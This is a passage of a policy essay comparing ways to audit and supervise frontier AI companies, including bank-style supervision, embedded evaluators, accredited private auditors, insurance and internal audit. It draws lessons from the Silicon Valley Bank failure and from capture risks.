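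Payment adds to the pressure on evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the AI companies they assess with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated. METR declines fees, but it still needs companies to invite it back.

Public officials would not depend on the companies for money, but they could face pressure from the government of the day, which might want to protect one company or punish another. Dividing the work would make either kind of pressure less effective. Nguyen and colleagues propose that separate bodies write the safety standards, build the shared testing tools and carry out the evaluations. Companies could pay for the tools but not for the standards.

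### Speed

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major AI models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, developers would have released two models during the eight months of the veterans' chatbot review, and five or six during the Dutch investigation of bulk data. The risks can change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later, it disclosed a campaign in which AI had done most of the work.

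A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may be out of date within weeks, but a finding about who can approve a release, or whether the company keeps usable logs, may hold for a year. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily, a fresh review after a major release or incident, and a deep review of management once or twice a year. Under their proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse when the company changed something those conclusions depended on.

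This schedule would suit a standing watchdog fairly well, because audit offices already know how to examine who is responsible for a decision and whether staff follow the rules. They are much less prepared for daily monitoring, which would need software inside the company and people who can interpret the software's alarms.

### Object

Most of the tools in the table had one job, so a watchdog could say what counted as a mistake. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and run for hours as an agent, and no single error rate covers all of that. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, argue that audits should do the same.

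They mainly argue that auditors can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company. For example, auditors might find a public chatbot well controlled while the company's engineers are using a stronger version with fewer safeguards and permission to change important files. Or the company might switch on a new tool the week after the test, much as Copilot Chat gained web search before inspectors had published their review of it. Thieves could also steal the model and run it without any of the safeguards the auditors had assessed.

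When auditors examine a whole company, they can end up reviewing committees and policies while the technology fails. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and security policies, but it had not fixed a flaw it knew about.

An audit of Microsoft would also have missed most of what was wrong at the veterans' department, where hospitals had no way to tell which records staff had written with AI. Even if someone else examined the developers thoroughly, inspectors general would still need to check how agencies use these models.

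### Consequence

In the cases above, publicity often took years to have an effect. Publicity might affect a company faster, since customers and investors can leave at any time. But they can react only to what they are allowed to read, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research.

Wills would let supervisors delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. To reduce the risks of internal deployment, these powers would have to cover models the company never plans to sell. But a supervisor who wrongly stops a model deprives people of any good it would have done, and supervisors have a personal reason to be too cautious, because the public notices accidents more readily than missing benefits.

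Officials may not need to use such powers often, if the Dutch intelligence committee is right that milder steps work partly because the services know it can take stronger ones.

### Five rival designs

| Design | Who examines the company | Why the company lets them in | Who pays them | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Public officials | The law requires it | The public, or companies through fees | The supervisor |
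| Embedded evaluators | Private evaluators | The government asks | Not settled | The government, case by case |
| Private auditors under public oversight | Accredited firms and nonprofits | A contract, perhaps required by law | Usually the company, at least at first | A regulator, if the law allows |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer or its experts | The company needs cover | The company, through premiums | The insurer, by refusing cover |
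| Internal audit | Employees, sometimes with outside specialists | The board requires it | The company | The company |

These designs can work together. For instance, a supervisor could read an internal auditor's reports and hire private specialists to test a model.

### Continuous supervision

Bank supervisors can read internal documents, question staff at every level, assess new products before launch and demand changes, all without first suspecting an offence. Wills wants officials to have the same combination of information and discretion over frontier AI developers. The officials would begin with regular reports on safety measures and test results, then ask for more if something worried them. At first, they might do little more than pass good practices from one company to another.

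The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that officials don't need a desk inside the company they oversee. He thinks it matters more that they have broad rights to information, watch continuously and know one company well.

The best argument for this design is that nobody yet knows which rules frontier AI needs. Supervisors can learn before they act, whereas a detailed law might soon be out of date. But when officials have discretion, companies may not know what they expect, and officials may treat similar companies differently. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion.

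One of those risks is capture, which happens when supervisors start to serve the companies they oversee. An official may go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, and AI companies pay far more than governments. Even officials who aren't motivated by money may come to share the views of a company's engineers about what is safe if they spend every day with them. Regulators can rotate staff between companies and make them wait before joining one they supervised. But rotation moves people just as they have learned how a company works.

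### Why supervisors did not stop Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve and a California regulator had examined the bank as often as the rules required. US law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, and this failure cost it about $16 billion. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) is therefore an unusually detailed account of how continuous supervision can fail.

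The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. By autumn 2022 its losses on paper were larger than its capital. The supervisors had noticed many of the warning signs:

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
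|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The bank relied on venture capital and private equity firms, whose deposits could leave quickly | Demanded better planning, but gave the bank the top rating for liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) |
| February 2021 | Serious faults in how it managed technology | Planned a formal agreement to fix them, then decided to keep monitoring |
| Autumn 2021 | Weak planning for withdrawals | Put off lower ratings for six months to gather evidence, and issued them in August 2022 |
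| June 2022 | Some of the largest paper losses of any bank they monitored | Kept concentrating on other problems |
| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of how rising interest rates would affect the bank | Planned a lower rating for early 2023 and a full review for May |

The supervisors had enough access but kept waiting for more evidence or another approval. They dropped the agreement in 2021 after learning that the Federal Reserve's lawyers would have to review it. That autumn, a new team hesitated to lower ratings that colleagues had given four months earlier. The Federal Reserve restricted some of the bank's acquisitions in September 2022, but this did not address the bonds.

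Staff were also poorly allocated. A planning tool designed for small banks recommended spending 3,920 hours examining the bank's loans in 2019 and 50 examining its liquidity. In June 2021 the bank became large enough for stricter supervision, but its new team was not complete until August 2022. By then its assets had grown from about $161 billion to $211 billion. The new examiners concentrated on how the bank managed risk and paid too little attention to its finances. AI overseers risk the same mistake if they follow Nguyen and colleagues, who recommend certifying companies' processes while the science of testing models is immature. Certifying processes is sensible only if somebody also keeps testing the models.

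The inspector general found little sign of regulatory capture. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. Officials considered removing him after deciding to lower the bank's ratings, but kept him on because his departure might have alerted the market. The inspector general heard of no case in which he had influenced supervision, but concluded that his position created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

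People still disagree about the underlying cause. BankRegBlog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* describes how the Federal Reserve's own review blamed a change in policy that had made supervision less assertive. The law firm Davis Polk emphasises that the inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff and did not blame such a change in culture. The difference matters for AI because better training and faster hiring could correct mistakes by staff, but would not help much if political leaders wanted supervisors to leave companies alone.

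One bank's failure cannot show how often supervision works. Supervisors may have saved other banks without the public knowing, because their findings are normally secret. The Federal Reserve (2023) made an exception for Silicon Valley Bank and released its files after the bank collapsed.

An AI supervisor could avoid some of these delays. The law could set a deadline for each serious finding, after which the supervisor would have to impose a restriction or publicly explain why not. The government could also assign a team before a company reached the legal threshold. Deadlines would reduce the discretion that Wills values, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors mostly used their discretion to wait.

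The bank's failure also suggests a role for inspectors general in frontier AI. They have no general right to enter an AI company, but they could examine the government agency that supervises it, including any material the company gave that agency. Congress could require such a review after every serious AI incident. Checking a sample of unresolved findings every year, without waiting for an incident, would be even better.

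### Evaluators embedded at the government's request

The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that Congress will create a supervisor in time. He wants the US government to ask companies to admit outside evaluators such as METR. Some evaluators would investigate incidents. Others would stay inside the companies, read internal messages and logs, talk to executives and alert officials if they saw an imminent danger.

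Leicht would not send officials because he thinks the government lacks the expertise. He also thinks departments are fighting over AI policy, so a team of experts could lose its influence if it belonged to the losing side. Another reason is that engineers speak more freely to evaluators they already know. And he does not want officials to take part in the daily life of private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does.

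Leicht's plan needs no new law. A senior White House official would phone a company's chief executive, and the company would probably agree because it feared something worse. Leicht admits that this way of governing is "not precisely constitutional" and would prefer legislation, but he does not expect any soon.

The plan's great advantage is that it could start quickly. But the White House could call about one company and ignore another, or stop calling. Inspectors general were protected by statute and still lost their posts overnight. An evaluator whose access depends on a phone call would have even less protection. There are also few organisations to send. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job and thinks Apollo Research is getting there, but he considers the others far from ready.

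Leicht takes the risk of capture seriously, because the familiarity that helps evaluators get information could also make them too lenient. He argues that they could be tougher if the government, rather than the company, decided whether they returned for later evaluations. This addresses evaluators' fear of losing access well, but not the leniency that comes from friendship or shared assumptions. He accepts that officials would have to oversee the evaluators, so the government would still need some of the expertise it lacks.

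### Private auditors under public oversight

Supporters of private auditing point out in Fortune (2026) that drug companies do not have the final say on their own clinical trials. Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed version of the idea for AI, grading audits by how much readers can rely on them.

At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months and could cost $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one it has deployed. They should find carelessness but could miss a determined fraud. At the two highest levels, auditors would stay for years and look for deliberate deception. They might use unannounced inspections and records that the company could not secretly alter.

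In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that only the lowest level could be achieved immediately, and recommended the second as a goal for the leading companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of the second level, such as staff interviews and extensive internal data, but covered only one subject.

They also want a public body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. It could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor who did poor work. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst and report accordingly.

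The small number of frontier AI companies makes it hard for their auditors to stay independent. In other fields, regulators start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier companies paying equal fees would get 20 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, which would make the market workable but leave auditors more dependent on each client.

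Some supporters also have a stake in the idea. The co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which also helps fund Brundage's institute, according to Fortune (2026). This is a reason to let others set the standards, though it does not make the supporters' arguments wrong, and people who have done this work know its problems best.

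### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would typically select and pay the private bodies that certify them. If five licensed auditors compete for work and one becomes known for passing companies quickly, developers in a hurry will choose it. The other four must then relax their standards or lose business, even without any bribery. A government could withdraw the lenient auditor's licence only if it noticed the leniency.

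Even some supporters of private verification see limits to competition. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom says a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to check a developer carefully and charge more for bad practices. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that withheld its records.

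Insurance would be much less effective against rare disasters than against frequent, moderate harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected $1 billion a year. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million a year, so it has little financial reason to demand safeguards that cost more than that.

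A shared fund would deal with the choice of auditor more directly. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. No company could then reward a friendly assessor with more work. The fund would not by itself give assessors access to a company's files, so they would also need a legal right to see them.

### An auditor inside the company

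Gomez and colleagues examine a less ambitious option, an internal audit department that reports directly to the company's board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing its most serious risks properly.

Internal auditors can see secret material without taking it out of the building, and they remember what managers promised last year. They could also respond quickly to an unexpected problem, since a limited review takes about six to eight weeks. One objection is that the company would be auditing itself. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a permanent chief auditor brings in outside specialists for the most important reviews and decides how much each may see.

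Outside specialists would make the work more credible, but the company would still decide what the public learned. Internal audit can also fail along with the company's other controls. For several years, Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit department did not properly check the people responsible for managing risk.

A law could require an AI company's internal auditor to send serious findings to a regulator at the same time as the board. US inspectors general similarly report to Congress as well as to their agencies. The regulator would learn of problems without keeping a large staff in every company. The company would still hire and pay the auditor, so the law should also require the company to justify any dismissal to the regulator beforehand, and let the regulator block one that looked like retaliation. Congress gets advance notice of an inspector general's removal but cannot block it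 under the notice rule.
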